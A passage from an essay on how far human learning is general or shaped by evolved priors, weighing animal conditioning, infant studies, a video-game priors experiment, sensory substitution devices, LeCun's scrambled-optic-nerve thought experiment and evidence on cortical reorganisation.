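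Rats connect tastes with illness, and sights and sounds with pain. Both groups had met the same cues, so the result can't mean that rats simply notice tastes more than lights. The original experiment lacked important controls, according to a later review, *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, but subsequent research supplied them. Garcia, McGowan and colleagues (1968), in *Cues*, found the same pattern using the size and flavour of food pellets. Rats learned to associate flavour with illness and size with shock, but not flavour with shock or size with illness.

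People seem to have a similar bias. *Classical Conditioning*, a review of this research, recounts how the psychologist Martin Seligman fell ill some hours after eating steak with béarnaise sauce. He could no longer stand the sauce, even after he knew that flu had made him ill. A single anecdote is weak evidence, but it illustrates a difficulty for Pope's suggestion that people can reprogram themselves by seeking out new information.

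In experiments from 1990, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka found a bias in what rhesus monkeys learn from each other. They showed some monkeys edited videotapes of another monkey reacting with fear to a toy snake and calmly to artificial flowers, and showed others tapes with the reactions swapped. The monkeys who saw fear of the snake became afraid of snakes, but those who saw fear of the flowers did not become afraid of flowers. In another test, monkeys learned to use pictures of snakes and flowers about equally well as signals for food, so they had no general trouble learning about flowers.

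Claims about people are harder to establish, because adults have had decades to learn. In 2007, Joshua New, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby showed people two versions of a photograph, alternating with a brief blank between them, until the viewer spotted what had changed. Viewers noticed changes to animals and people faster and more reliably than changes to objects, including vehicles. The researchers argued that experience can't explain this, because a modern city-dweller's safety depends far more on watching cars than on watching animals. But animals move unpredictably and are common in children's books, so a general learner might pick up the habit of watching them. Photographs of animals may also differ from photographs of vehicles in ways that are hard to control for.

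The Wason selection task shows how misleading this kind of inference can be. People see four cards and must choose which to turn over to test a rule, such as "if a card has an even number on one side, the other side is red". Most fail to turn over the card whose visible side is not red. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18. In a discussion with Alexander, Yudkowsky gave the conventional explanation that people have built-in cheater detectors. A commenter then tried the task on text-davinci-003, a language model from OpenAI. It failed the standard version ten times out of ten, but succeeded nine times out of ten when the rule concerned hands on hot stoves. Nothing in the model's design gave it an instinct for stoves, so training data alone can produce this sort of unevenness. This was an informal test of one model and doesn't show how people do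 the task, but it considerably weakens the argument that uneven performance is evidence of a built-in instinct.

#### Knowledge in infancy

Psychologists study infants to find out what is innate, because infants have had less time to learn. Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge proposes that people begin life with a few separate systems for reasoning about objects, agents, number and space. Much of the evidence comes from measuring how long babies look at things, since they tend to look longer at what is new or surprising. Six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 by this measure but not 8 from 12, which suggests a rough sense of number. Babies as young as two months expect an object to move as one connected, bounded whole.

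A two-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours looking at the world, though, so an ability can appear early without being innate. Yudkowsky pointed out in his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, that the visual cortex isn't a blank slate just because it develops poorly without visual input. Every ancestral child saw light, so genes for building a visual system could rely on it. Controlling what a young animal experiences gives stronger evidence. Zador cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw them, and young deer mice that dug burrows like those of their biological parents even though foster mothers of another species had raised them.

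### A game without familiar clues

Built-in knowledge and knowledge from childhood both help adults learn faster, and researchers have measured their combined effect. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) designed a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a hostile pink creature, picks up a key and opens a door. They didn't tell players the goal. They then hid different clues by changing the game's appearance but not its structure or shortest solution, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

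| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the key, door, spikes and other objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures disguise which surfaces can be walked on or climbed | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (dangers look like coins and ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As in the disguised-surface version, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
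| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, which kept normal physics, players wandered almost at random, and many gave up even after the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Some said they could finish only by memorising the game. Turning the whole screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time only to about 3 minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. The researchers could hardly finish a version that combined the visual disguise with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

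To check that the disguised games weren't simply harder to make out, Dubey and colleagues trained an AI agent on smaller versions. Most of the changes made no significant difference to the agent's performance. The exception was making similar surfaces look different, which nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. The agent used a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, so its designers had in effect built in the assumption that things that look alike behave alike.

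The results are good evidence that human learning speed depends on prior knowledge, but they leave part of the human advantage unexplained. On a small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent needed about 4 million, more than a thousand times as many. Hiding all the visual clues in the larger game slowed people about elevenfold. If it slowed them as much in the small game, they would still need only about a hundredth as many actions as the agent, though this comparison is rough because the games differ. The remaining advantage could come from knowledge that people could still use without those clues, such as the idea that a game has a goal, or from a better way of learning.

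It is also unclear how much of this knowledge is innate. Children have to learn that keys open doors, but the expectation that the world contains distinct objects appears by two months and may be partly innate. Hiding the objects in the game hurt players' performance more than hiding what the objects were. Dubey and colleagues suggest that knowledge matters more the earlier children acquire it. Their results fit this, but they ranked only a few kinds of knowledge, using a single game. The experiment can't separate what evolution contributed from what players learned in childhood, since every player had both.

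Prior knowledge can also make people miss things. In another game, the researchers placed a robot, a princess and some invisible rewards on the screen. All thirty human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Limits on memory and speed

Some constraints on human learning apply across subjects. One is the capacity of working memory, which holds the information a person is using at the moment. In 1956 George Miller put this capacity at about seven items, and later work by Nelson Cowan suggests about four when people can't rehearse or group them. In a well-known 1980 study, one student practiced repeating lists of digits for more than 230 hours. His limit rose from 7 digits to 79, largely because he learned to group them as running times. The practice didn't raise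 his limit in general, since he could still repeat only about six letters.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated the speed of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or around 10 characters a second, and English is predictable enough that each character carries only about 1 bit. A Rubik's cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits. The best blindfolded solvers memorise an arrangement in about five and a half seconds, or 12 bits a second. The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits a second.

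This estimate counts only the choices that the task distinguishes, such as which key a typist presses. It leaves out the force of each finger and the constant adjustments that keep the typist upright, so it probably understates what the whole nervous system does. It is more convincing as a measure of deliberate thought and action. At 10 bits a second for sixteen hours a day, eighty years comes to about 2 gigabytes. If learning facts is about as slow as Zheng and Meister think, the slow rate indirectly limits generality, because one person can master only a few of the subjects that the human learning process could handle. A machine that learned in a similar way but took in information much faster could therefore cover a wider range of subjects in a realistic time.

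### Coding, running and chess

Yudkowsky's comparison of running with coding lacks a common measure, and the answer reverses depending on the measure chosen. People are mediocre sprinters compared with other species, since a cheetah is about twice as fast as the fastest human, but they are the only animals that write software. They are much better at running than at coding if the measure is how much teaching they need. Almost every healthy toddler learns to run without lessons, while programming takes months or years of study and many students give up.

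Human skill can also be judged against machine performance, as LeCun's side of the argument does for chess. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because a program that beats him easily is not particularly hard to write. They conclude that people adapt very well to tasks that mattered in evolution but can't adapt to many others at a high level.

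Losing to a machine doesn't by itself show that a skill lies outside what evolution prepared people for. Cars beat every runner and forklifts beat every weightlifter, although running and lifting mattered a great deal to our ancestors. Chess results also depend on both what a player has learned and how fast the player can search. IBM's Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and no human can consider more than a few. Carlsen's skill shows that a brain with no instinct for chess can learn it to a level that computers took decades to surpass, though his defeats show that this level is far from the best possible. So chess is a strong argument against treating human performance as a limit on what is possible, but a weaker one against human breadth.

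A better version of the argument compares how hard different tasks are for machines. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that it was easier to make computers match people at chess than at walking or seeing. Moravec attributed this to evolution. In a 1988 passage that Zador quotes, he called people "prodigious Olympians in perceptual and motor areas" and described abstract thought as a recent trick that is not all that difficult in itself. This supports Yudkowsky, because it suggests that hundreds of millions of years of selection brought people much closer to the best possible performance at moving than at reasoning.

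However, the skills that are hard for machines change over time. In 2019 Zador wrote that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and language models overturned much of that judgement within a few years. How hard a skill is for machines depends partly on the data available. People have written an enormous amount of text and code, but there is no comparable record of the forces in a hand as it loads a dishwasher. Moravec's explanation may still be right, but the order in which machines master skills is not a reliable measure of how much evolution contributed to each.

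### Skills that selection never targeted

Reading is a closer comparison because it serves much the same purpose as listening. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so selection has had little chance to adapt brains to it. Children pick up speech from the people around them but need years of teaching to read. Yet most literate adults read more than 200 words a minute, faster than people normally talk. The evolved bias makes speech much easier to learn than reading, but it apparently makes little difference to the level that practised adults reach, although some people struggle with reading even after good teaching.

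Mathematics fits this pattern less neatly. Adults have used written symbols to build algebra and calculus on top of an infant's coarse sense of number. But hardly anyone can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head, however much schooling they have, while a cheap calculator does it instantly. People can easily learn the method, but their working memory is too limited to carry it out mentally.

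Evolved perception can be dangerous in flying. The inner ear can't distinguish a steady banked turn from level flight, so a pilot in cloud may feel level while the aircraft spirals downwards. In 1954, researchers at the University of Illinois tested twenty pilots without instrument training in simulated cloud, and all of them lost control, after an average of 178 seconds. Pilots overcome this by learning to trust their instruments and ignore what they feel, though their inner ears stay the same. People can therefore become competent in a setting that their evolved senses misread, provided someone has built suitable instruments and worked out how to teach their use.

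### A human brain in an octopus's body

Chollet doubted that a newly created human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body. He wrote that the brain has hardcoded expectations of a body with hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head, and that human intelligence needs these expectations to take control of the body. One example is the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which turns the eyes to compensate when the head moves.

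If the brain's control of movement turns out to be too rigid to adapt to a very different body, Yudkowsky's explanation is that none of our ancestors ever had to control a random one. But he expected that people at a console could learn to control an octopus-like robot with their full deliberate intelligence, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. He added that human motor cortex is probably not the best possible, and that an AI might practise on randomly generated bodies for three days and then quickly learn to control any new body of that class.

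The console changes the problem because its designers would fit it to human hands and eyes. It shows what a person can do with tools, whereas Chollet asked about a brain without them. His own example is also underspecified. About two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms and control much of the detail of their movement, so a human brain in charge of the arms might have less to learn than he supposed, or might be unable to communicate with them at all.

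The video-game results offer a little evidence about how people handle new controls. Players took about a minute longer when the arrow keys were reversed, but the game's own designers nearly failed when the keys were scrambled, gravity was reversed and the screen was disguised. People seem to cope well with one broken expectation when the rest of the situation still makes sense. The octopus's body would break nearly all of them at once. A newborn brain would have no prior experience to draw on, so the outcome would depend on how firmly its expectations are wired in. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can test a milder version by sending a brain information through a sense that did not evolve to carry it.

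## What sensory substitution shows about learning from a new input

In the 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita set out to convey camera images to blind people through their skin. He and his colleagues announced a working system in *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969), and *Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) reported detailed results. Pope cites sensory substitution as evidence that brain architecture is only a loose constraint, so it matters how much users of these devices learn and how well they perform.

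### A camera and a dental chair

The user sat in a dental chair and turned two wheels to aim a television camera. Electronics reduced the picture to a grid of 20 by 20 points, each linked to a small vibrator in the back of the chair. A vibrator vibrated 60 times a second when its part of the picture was bright, and otherwise stayed still. Each picture therefore carried at most 400 bits, while about a million nerve fibres leave each eye.

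People asked to tell a circle from a square or a triangle were still close to guessing after 60 attempts when the camera was fixed and they got no feedback. When they could sweep the camera across the shapes and were told about their mistakes, they got every answer right by the third block of 18 trials, usually within a second. They then practised on about 25 objects, including a coffee cup and a telephone. A new object could take 15 minutes to identify at first, but often took less than 10 seconds by the fifth time. They also learned new objects faster as the collection grew.

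Controlling the camera changed users' experience as well as their scores. They described feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. Some ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the image. *Length and orientation constancy learning in 2-dimensions with auditory sensory substitution* also stresses the role of self-initiated movement when people learn to judge lengths and angles by ear.

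White and colleagues compared six experienced blind users, who felt the 400 points on their backs, with six sighted people, who looked at the same points on a screen. The two groups made only one mistake between them in 480 judgements of whether bars were vertical or horizontal, and were about equally fast. On a harder task, judging which way a chequerboard tilted, the blind users were right 83 per cent of the time and took 8.4 seconds, compared with 97 per cent and 2.8 seconds for the sighted group. Part of the delay came from turning the wheels. Touch can evidently carry a crude picture almost as well as sight for some purposes, but the chair provided only a crude picture.

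### What trained users achieve

The BrainPort, a modern descendant of the chair, has a camera on sunglasses and a grid of 400 electrodes that rests on the tongue. Brighter points produce stronger tingling. For *The Functional Performance of the BrainPort V100 Device* (2016), Grant, Spencer and colleagues gave blind adults ten hours of training and followed them for a year.

At the end, 52 of the 57 people who finished could find a named object among four on a black cloth more often than by chance, with two minutes for each attempt. Thirty-three could find a particular sign in a five-metre corridor within ten minutes. Thirty-three could read at least six of ten short words, which were the same at every test, with up to three minutes for each word. This reading result fell short of the researchers' target.

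These figures make the results look somewhat better than they were. Another 18 people dropped out of the trial, and if they count as failures, the success rate falls from 91 to 69 per cent for objects and from 58 to 44 per cent for signs. The trial had no comparison group, and some of its authors worked for the manufacturer. Grant and colleagues report that participants used the device for about 900 minutes a quarter, or ten minutes a day, which was no more than the trial required. People who found it very useful would presumably have used it more.

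Other attempts to train people on the BrainPort had mixed results too. Nau, Pintar and colleagues gave 18 blind adults up to six hours of training a day for a week and reported "some functional improvement". In *Poor resolution at the back of the tongue is the bottleneck*, only 17 of 29 blind trainees completed every step. Some of the others had made no progress after 12 hours, and some couldn't feel the strongest stimulation or keep the device in their mouths.

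Hearing can carry more detail. The vOICe, a program by the Dutch engineer Peter Meijer, scans each picture from left to right and turns it into about a second of sound. Higher points become higher notes, and brighter points become louder ones. In *'Visual' Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution*, Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi (2012) trained nine people, eight of them blind from birth, for an average of 73 hours, then tested them with an eye chart in which the letter E points in one of four directions.

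Their acuity ranged from 20/600 to 20/200. A person with 20/200 acuity can make out at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can make out at 200. Five of the nine did better than 20/400, the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness. But each answer took about nine seconds, even though the picture contained only one large letter. The researchers estimate that the signal contained about 25,000 pixels and that the typical user extracted as much detail as about 4,500 would hold. So users of The vOICe miss most of the detail in its signal, whereas the dental chair removed most of the detail before it reached the skin.

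Performance in crowded scenes is less certain. *‘Visual’ Acuity* describes users who avoided obstacles in busy corridors and one who could recognise facial expressions, but these are anecdotes from training, not measured results. *'Visual’ parsing can be taught quickly without visual experience during critical periods* reports that blind adults can learn to divide an image into its parts after an average of about 71 hours of training. This is encouraging, but a still image is far easier to divide into parts than a street scene.

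Recent research hasn't filled these gaps. Moon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Early acquisition efficiency in visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, complain that researchers usually report how accurate people become and neglect how long they take. A 2026 review of a neighbouring field, *Audio-motor and related audio-spatial interventions for spatial function*, found ten studies with 151 participants in total, and only two studies explicitly reported assigning people to groups at random. Some newer aids guide the user's movements instead of sending pictures, such as the bracelet described in *Enhancing grasping ability with vibrational guidance*, which vibrates to steer the wearer's hand towards an object. Such aids may well be more practical, but the wearer no longer has to interpret an image, so they offer little evidence about how flexible perception is.

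### Perceiving or working it out

Taking nine seconds to recognize a letter seems more like solving a puzzle than seeing. In 2012 the philosopher Ophelia Deroy and the psychologist Malika Auvray argued that using sensory substitution devices is like reading. A reader learns a code on top of a sense that already works, and still sees the letters even after understanding them becomes automatic. Similarly, someone who uses The vOICe still hears sounds. On this view, users have learned to interpret touch or hearing rather than gained a new form of vision.

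Bach-y-Rita, in *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness*, argued the opposite, that "we see with our brain, not our eyes". The early experiments partly support him. People who duck from a looming image don't seem to be reasoning about vibrations. The grid in the dental chair also had a gap down the middle, at least twice as wide as the other spaces, but no user noticed it, and a stripe that crossed it seemed to move smoothly. Someone consciously decoding buzzes on the skin should have felt the jump. In 2010, Meijer and the psychologist Jamie Ward described two long-term users of The vOICe who reported visual experiences, but both had gone blind later in life, so the sounds may have prompted visual memories.

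Beginners, at least, rely heavily on inference. Haigh, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *How well do you see what you hear?*, found that blindfolded people with no training on The vOICe scored well above chance on an acuity test. Kucinkas, Retsa and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility*, gave sixty sighted adults a single session with simple shapes and asked how they had approached the task. The most common answer was that they had deliberately matched high and low notes to positions. Brain scans don't settle whether people are inferring, because activity in the visual cortex during these tasks could reflect mental imagery.

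The two accounts are compatible if practice turns inference into perception, as it seems to with reading. But they have different implications for human generality. Fast, automatic perception through the tongue would suggest that the brain's sensory processing is flexible. Slow decoding would mainly be another example of people using deliberate thought to cope with something new, which nobody in this dispute denies they can do.

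### The same world by another route

The devices in these experiments all present the world that eyes evolved to handle. The picture that reaches the tongue still contains solid objects that hide one another and grow larger as they approach. A blind adult already knows what a cup is from handling cups, and has to learn only how one appears through the device. The experiments therefore show that human learning is fairly independent of how information arrives, but they show much less about which kinds of problem people can learn to solve.

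Blind programmers use software that reads code aloud or displays it in braille, so code can reach a person through the eyes, ears or fingertips. None of these routes makes it easier to track how one change affects a million lines of code. Yudkowsky argued that people have no built-in equipment for that problem, and receiving the code through a different sense doesn't provide it.

The results do count against some theories of the time, noted by White and colleagues, that traced the perception of shape to specialised detectors in or near the eye. If these detectors were essential, people should have found it very hard to recognise shapes through the skin, but they learned simple ones within minutes. The researchers called the conclusion that the detectors were not essential tentative, because their display was so crude. The finding supports the part of Pope's fifth premise that concerns the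 input channel, but Yudkowsky had not claimed that human abilities were tied to particular senses.

### Senses that people lack

Devices that add a new sense are a harder test than substitution, since human ancestors never had the input. In 2005 Saskia Nagel, Peter König and colleagues built a belt ringed with vibrators and used a compass to keep the one facing north switched on. Four people wore it for six weeks. The belt improved their performance on orientation tasks, and two of the four said that their experience of space had changed qualitatively. With so few people and no way to check such reports, this evidence is suggestive at best. The belt also helped with a task people can already do without it, since they keep their bearings from landmarks, the sun and a sense of how far they have turned.

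People can also learn at least the rudiments of echolocation, a sense that humans don't normally use, starting from ordinary hearing. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. In 2021, the psychologist Lore Thaler and her colleagues reported teaching the technique to 12 blind and 14 sighted people over ten weeks. Both groups got better at judging the size and orientation of objects and at navigating. Goldfeder and colleagues list echolocation among the things that many animals do and humans can't do at a high level, and they are right about the level, because a bat can catch a moth in the dark.

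A stronger test would supply data that has nothing to do with objects or space. In a 2015 talk, the neuroscientist David Eagleman described feeding live stock-market data through a vibrating vest to a wearer who was learning to make buying and selling decisions. Success would be evidence that human learning is broad, but failure would be hard to interpret because share prices may be nearly as unpredictable as coin flips.

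### The scrambled optic nerve

In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun imagines leaving a person's eyes intact but cutting the optic nerve and inserting a device that connects the nerve's million fibres to the brain in a random but fixed order. Signals from two points that are side by side in the world would then reach distant places in the visual cortex, where neurons connect mostly to their near neighbours. He says there is "no way in hell" that the person would learn to see equally well, even if the operation took place in infancy.

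The scramble destroys no information. Suppose that $x$ is the list of signals from the eye and $P$ is the scramble, so that the brain receives $Px$. If the first layer of a neural network computes $Wx$ from normal images, a network with the weights $WP^{-1}$ gets the same result from scrambled ones:

$$(WP^{-1})(Px) = Wx$$

When every unit in that layer connects to every point of the image and the weights start out random, the network learns, on average, exactly as well from scrambled pictures as from normal ones. A convolutional network does worse on scrambled pictures because it detects patterns in small patches, and a patch of a scrambled picture contains points from all over the scene.

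A learner can even work out the original layout. Neighbouring points in ordinary pictures tend to have similar brightness, so points whose signals rise and fall together are probably close to each other. In 2007 Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues showed that about a thousand images, far fewer than a child sees in a day, are enough to recover the approximate positions of about a thousand shuffled pixels.

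LeCun's prediction is therefore about wiring. An adult with a scrambled nerve could presumably still tell light from dark and notice flicker, since neither depends on where the signals arrive. Recognising a face would require the brain to compare points whose signals now arrive far apart, and adult neurons can't grow nearly enough long connections for that. An infant would have a better chance, because early wiring is more changeable and the eye's activity helps to organise it, but would still need an enormous amount of rewiring. LeCun claims only that vision would be worse than normal, which seems very likely, though he offers no experiment and it would be unethical to run one on a child.

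The results from substitution devices fit his explanation. White and colleagues drew on the psychologist James Gibson, whose theory implied that people would learn easily as long as touch preserved "the same temporal and spatial adjacencies" as sight. The dental chair preserved them, even across its gap. People who wear goggles that turn everything upside down also learn to move around within days, and inversion leaves every point with the same neighbours.

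Kucinkas and colleagues tested another orderly rearrangement. One group of twenty learned the usual code of The vOICe, in which pitch gives height and time gives horizontal position. A second group learned a version with pitch and time swapped, and a third heard an arbitrary single tone for each picture. On new shapes, the first two groups did better than chance, the second only narrowly, and the third did not. The usual code beat the swapped one by about 9 percentage points overall. The difference was not statistically significant, but groups of twenty are too small to show that the codes are equally good. The single tones were also harder to tell apart than the other sounds and encoded nothing about the picture, so the third group's results don't show the effect of scrambling. A closer test would shuffle the 400 points of a display on the back or tongue and measure how much volunteers could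 still learn.

LeCun takes the thought experiment to show that people are highly specialised. It does show a strong inductive bias, but the bias rarely hinders ordinary seeing, because light from neighbouring points in the world lands on neighbouring points in the eye. It becomes a hindrance with data that has no natural layout. For example, a laboratory can measure the activity of some 20,000 genes in a tumour. A doctor who looked at the measurements as a grid of grey squares would see something like static, whatever order they came in, but a statistical program can use the same numbers to tell types of cancer apart. People usually study such data by having a computer turn it into a chart that places similar tumours close together, so that they can see the groups.

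## How the cortex changes after blindness, amputation or injury

Blindness, amputation and surgery all change what reaches the cortex, as LeCun's imaginary scrambling of the optic nerve would, and researchers have studied the effects for decades. Their findings help test the second half of Pope's fifth premise, that the brain repurposes the regions that served a lost sense. If a region that evolved for sight can do quite different work, the brain's evolved layout constrains learning only loosely.

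### One circuit, repeated

The premise is based on the idea that the cortex consists of many copies of much the same circuit, and that each region learns to process whatever signals reach it. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed the repeated circuit in 1978. The cortex has similar layers and narrow columns of cells almost everywhere, and he suggested that a visual region differs from an auditory one mainly in its connections. In a 2015 essay on LessWrong, Jacob Cannell extended the idea into a theory of the whole mind, which he called the "universal learning machine". He argued that evolution supplied the learning rules, the reward signals, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that people learn nearly everything else. According to *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp considered the cortex "fundamentally tabula rasa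 at birth", a blank slate.

A small genome could specify a uniform cortex, because the same growth rules could build every region. But a small genome can also encode specific skills, as the digit-recognising network showed.

Yudkowsky took the other side in his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI. He expected genes to make visual cortex better at vision than generic cortex would be, even though it needs visual input to develop. He thought that if a tenth of ancestral children had grown up in total darkness, evolution could have found a way around this need. For instance, the retina might send made-up shapes to the brain so that the visual system could wire itself without light. Bedny's encyclopedia entry *Neuroplasticity* (2024) describes something similar that does happen, in which waves of spontaneous activity spread from the retina to the cortex before vision begins.

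Experience matters on both views, so evidence that the cortex changes with experience can't decide between them. They differ about what should happen when a region receives the wrong kind of input. If the cortex is uniform, the region should handle that input about as well as the region that normally does the job, but if the cortex is specialised, it should do so badly or not at all. Yudkowsky said that a blank-slate visual cortex ought to take control of octopus eyes easily. Nobody has tried that, but an experiment on ferrets came close.

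### Three tests

Some neuroscientists think that brain regions never take on a new kind of processing. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) set three conditions for this kind of reorganisation, reviewed the classic studies and concluded that it does not exist.

1. The region responds to a new input or, if it controls movement, produces a new output.
2. It carries out a new computation, one that the same region does not carry out in a typical brain.
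3. The rest of the brain uses the result to guide behaviour.

Tamar Makin and John Krakauer dispute the usual explanation of how people recover from injuries and how blind people develop remarkable skills, but they don't deny that either happens. In a summary by the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, where Makin works, Krakauer accepts that such stories "may well be true". Connections in the brain strengthen and weaken throughout life. When a region loses its main input, a weak input that was there all along can start to drive it, which neuroscientists call unmasking. Makin and Krakauer argue that this kind of change is enough to explain the recoveries and skills.

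In mice, each whisker has its own small patch of cortex. In 2021, researchers destroyed one patch to see whether neighbouring neurons would start responding to its whisker. None did, but some neighbours that had already responded to that whisker before the injury responded more strongly afterwards. This happened only when the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, so that the mouse had to rely on the one that remained.

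### Ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

Signals from the eye normally reach visual cortex through the visual part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. In the 1980s and 1990s, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on ferrets, which are born with very immature brains, on their first day of life. They diverted fibres from the retina into the auditory part of the thalamus, which passed the signals on to auditory cortex.

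In 2000 Sharma, Sur and colleagues reported that when these animals grew up, their rewired auditory cortex contained a map of edge angles like the one in normal visual cortex. Neurons in visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, and neurons that prefer similar angles sit together. Neurons in the rewired cortex were about as selective, although their map was less orderly. The connections between patches of the rewired cortex had also come to partly resemble those in visual cortex. The surgeons had not touched the cortex itself, so these changes must have come from the new input.

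Von Melchner, Sur and colleagues tested whether the animals could use this input. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds. The ferrets treated a light that reached the rewired side as a light rather than a sound, even after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay on that side. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals largely stopped detecting the light but could still detect sounds.

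Makin and Krakauer grant that the auditory cortex had a new input and a new map of angles. They argue that the behaviour doesn't meet the third condition, because an animal can notice a light without using a map of angles. Auditory cortex already detects signals, so they read the result as generic signal detection on an unusual input. They also point out that this connection would not form without surgery.

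This reading seems too narrow, because von Melchner and colleagues also reported that the ferrets could tell fine stripes from coarse ones through the rewired pathway, which takes more than detecting light. The ferrets could see finer stripes through the normal pathway. We would expect that difference if Yudkowsky's view were right, but it is weak evidence for his view because the diverted fibres may have carried less detail to begin with.

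The experimenters suggested a simpler explanation, which Makin and Krakauer quote with approval: the first cortical areas to receive signals from the senses "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". Makin and Krakauer take this as evidence against reorganisation, since a region that could always process pictures did not have to change to do so. But the explanation is also a version of Mountcastle's hypothesis, limited to the first sensory areas. Pope's argument depends on auditory cortex being able to handle vision, and it matters little whether the region acquired this ability or always had it. The limit matters more, because auditory and visual cortex resemble each other more than either resembles the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that is important for planning, and nobody knows what would have happened if the surgeons had sent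 the fibres there.

### Visual cortex in people born blind

Vision takes up more than a third of the cortex in primates, so in someone born blind a large area never receives its normal input, but it is still active. In 1996, Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found that the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, became active when blind people read Braille. Later studies found activity in the visual cortex of people born blind when they listened to sounds, understood sentences, did arithmetic or remembered words.

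Activity alone doesn't show that a region is doing anything useful, so researchers have tested this with magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends a brief pulse that disrupts the cortex underneath. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues found that pulses over the visual cortex doubled the errors that blind people made when reading Braille, compared with pulses fired into the air.

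Makin and Krakauer find the Braille result suspicious because pulses over the visual cortex did more harm than pulses over the touch region for the reading hand. The visual cortex should not matter more to touch than the touch region does. In a 2004 experiment, pulses over the visual cortex also interfered with how blind people processed the meaning of words, so the Braille errors may have come from disrupted language. Makin and Krakauer also warn that the effects of repeated pulses spread well beyond the area under the coil.

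A stroke patient provides evidence that doesn't depend on magnetic stimulation. In 2000, Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind from birth, who could no longer read Braille after a stroke damaged the visual cortex on both sides of her brain, though she could still feel the dots. Her case is some evidence that the activity in blind people's visual cortex helps them read Braille and isn't merely a side effect. But she is only one patient, and strokes often damage neighboring regions too.

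#### The same job through another sense

The more cautious explanation is that a visual region keeps its function but gets its information from another sense. There is good evidence for this outside the primary visual cortex. One region that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people when they feel the shape of a hand or recognise a posture from sound. Another region that normally tracks visual motion responds to moving sounds. Sighted adults who learn to read Braille by touch activate the area they use for printed words. Researchers can also detect faint traces of sounds in the visual cortex of sighted people, which suggests that the connections needed for this exist in everyone.

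Experiments on deaf cats test the idea more directly, because researchers can temporarily switch off a patch of a cat's cortex by cooling it. In 2010, Stephen Lomber and colleagues compared three cats born deaf with three hearing cats. The deaf cats were better at detecting motion and at locating lights at the far edge of their view. When the researchers cooled an auditory area that normally helps to locate sounds, the deaf cats located lights only about as well as the hearing cats. So this area was still locating things, but by sight. Cooling the primary auditory cortex made no difference. In a related study, cooling a visual area abolished the ability to turn towards lights in both deaf and hearing cats, so the auditory cortex could not replace that visual area.

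Primary regions may be more flexible when the loss comes even earlier. *Short-Term Visual Deprivation, Tactile Acuity, and Haptic Solid Shape Discrimination* describes an experiment on opossums, which are born at a very early stage of development. Researchers removed both eyes from four-day-old pups. In adulthood, neurons in what would have been the animals' primary visual cortex responded to touch, sound or both. These responses look like a new input, the first of the three conditions, but they don't show what the neurons did with that input or whether the animals benefited.

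#### Language and mathematics

Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, goes further in *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017), arguing that developing cortex can take on a wide range of unrelated functions. The word "pluripotent" normally describes stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue. Her evidence is that the visual cortex of people born blind responds to the grammatical structure of sentences and to the difficulty of equations. Language and mathematics have little in common with detecting edges, so these responses are hard to explain if visual regions keep their usual function.

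Makin and Krakauer reply that experiments on complex tasks leave too many other explanations open. An obvious one is attention, since a difficult sentence takes more effort than an easy one. Signals related to that effort might reach the visual cortex even if it doesn't process grammar.

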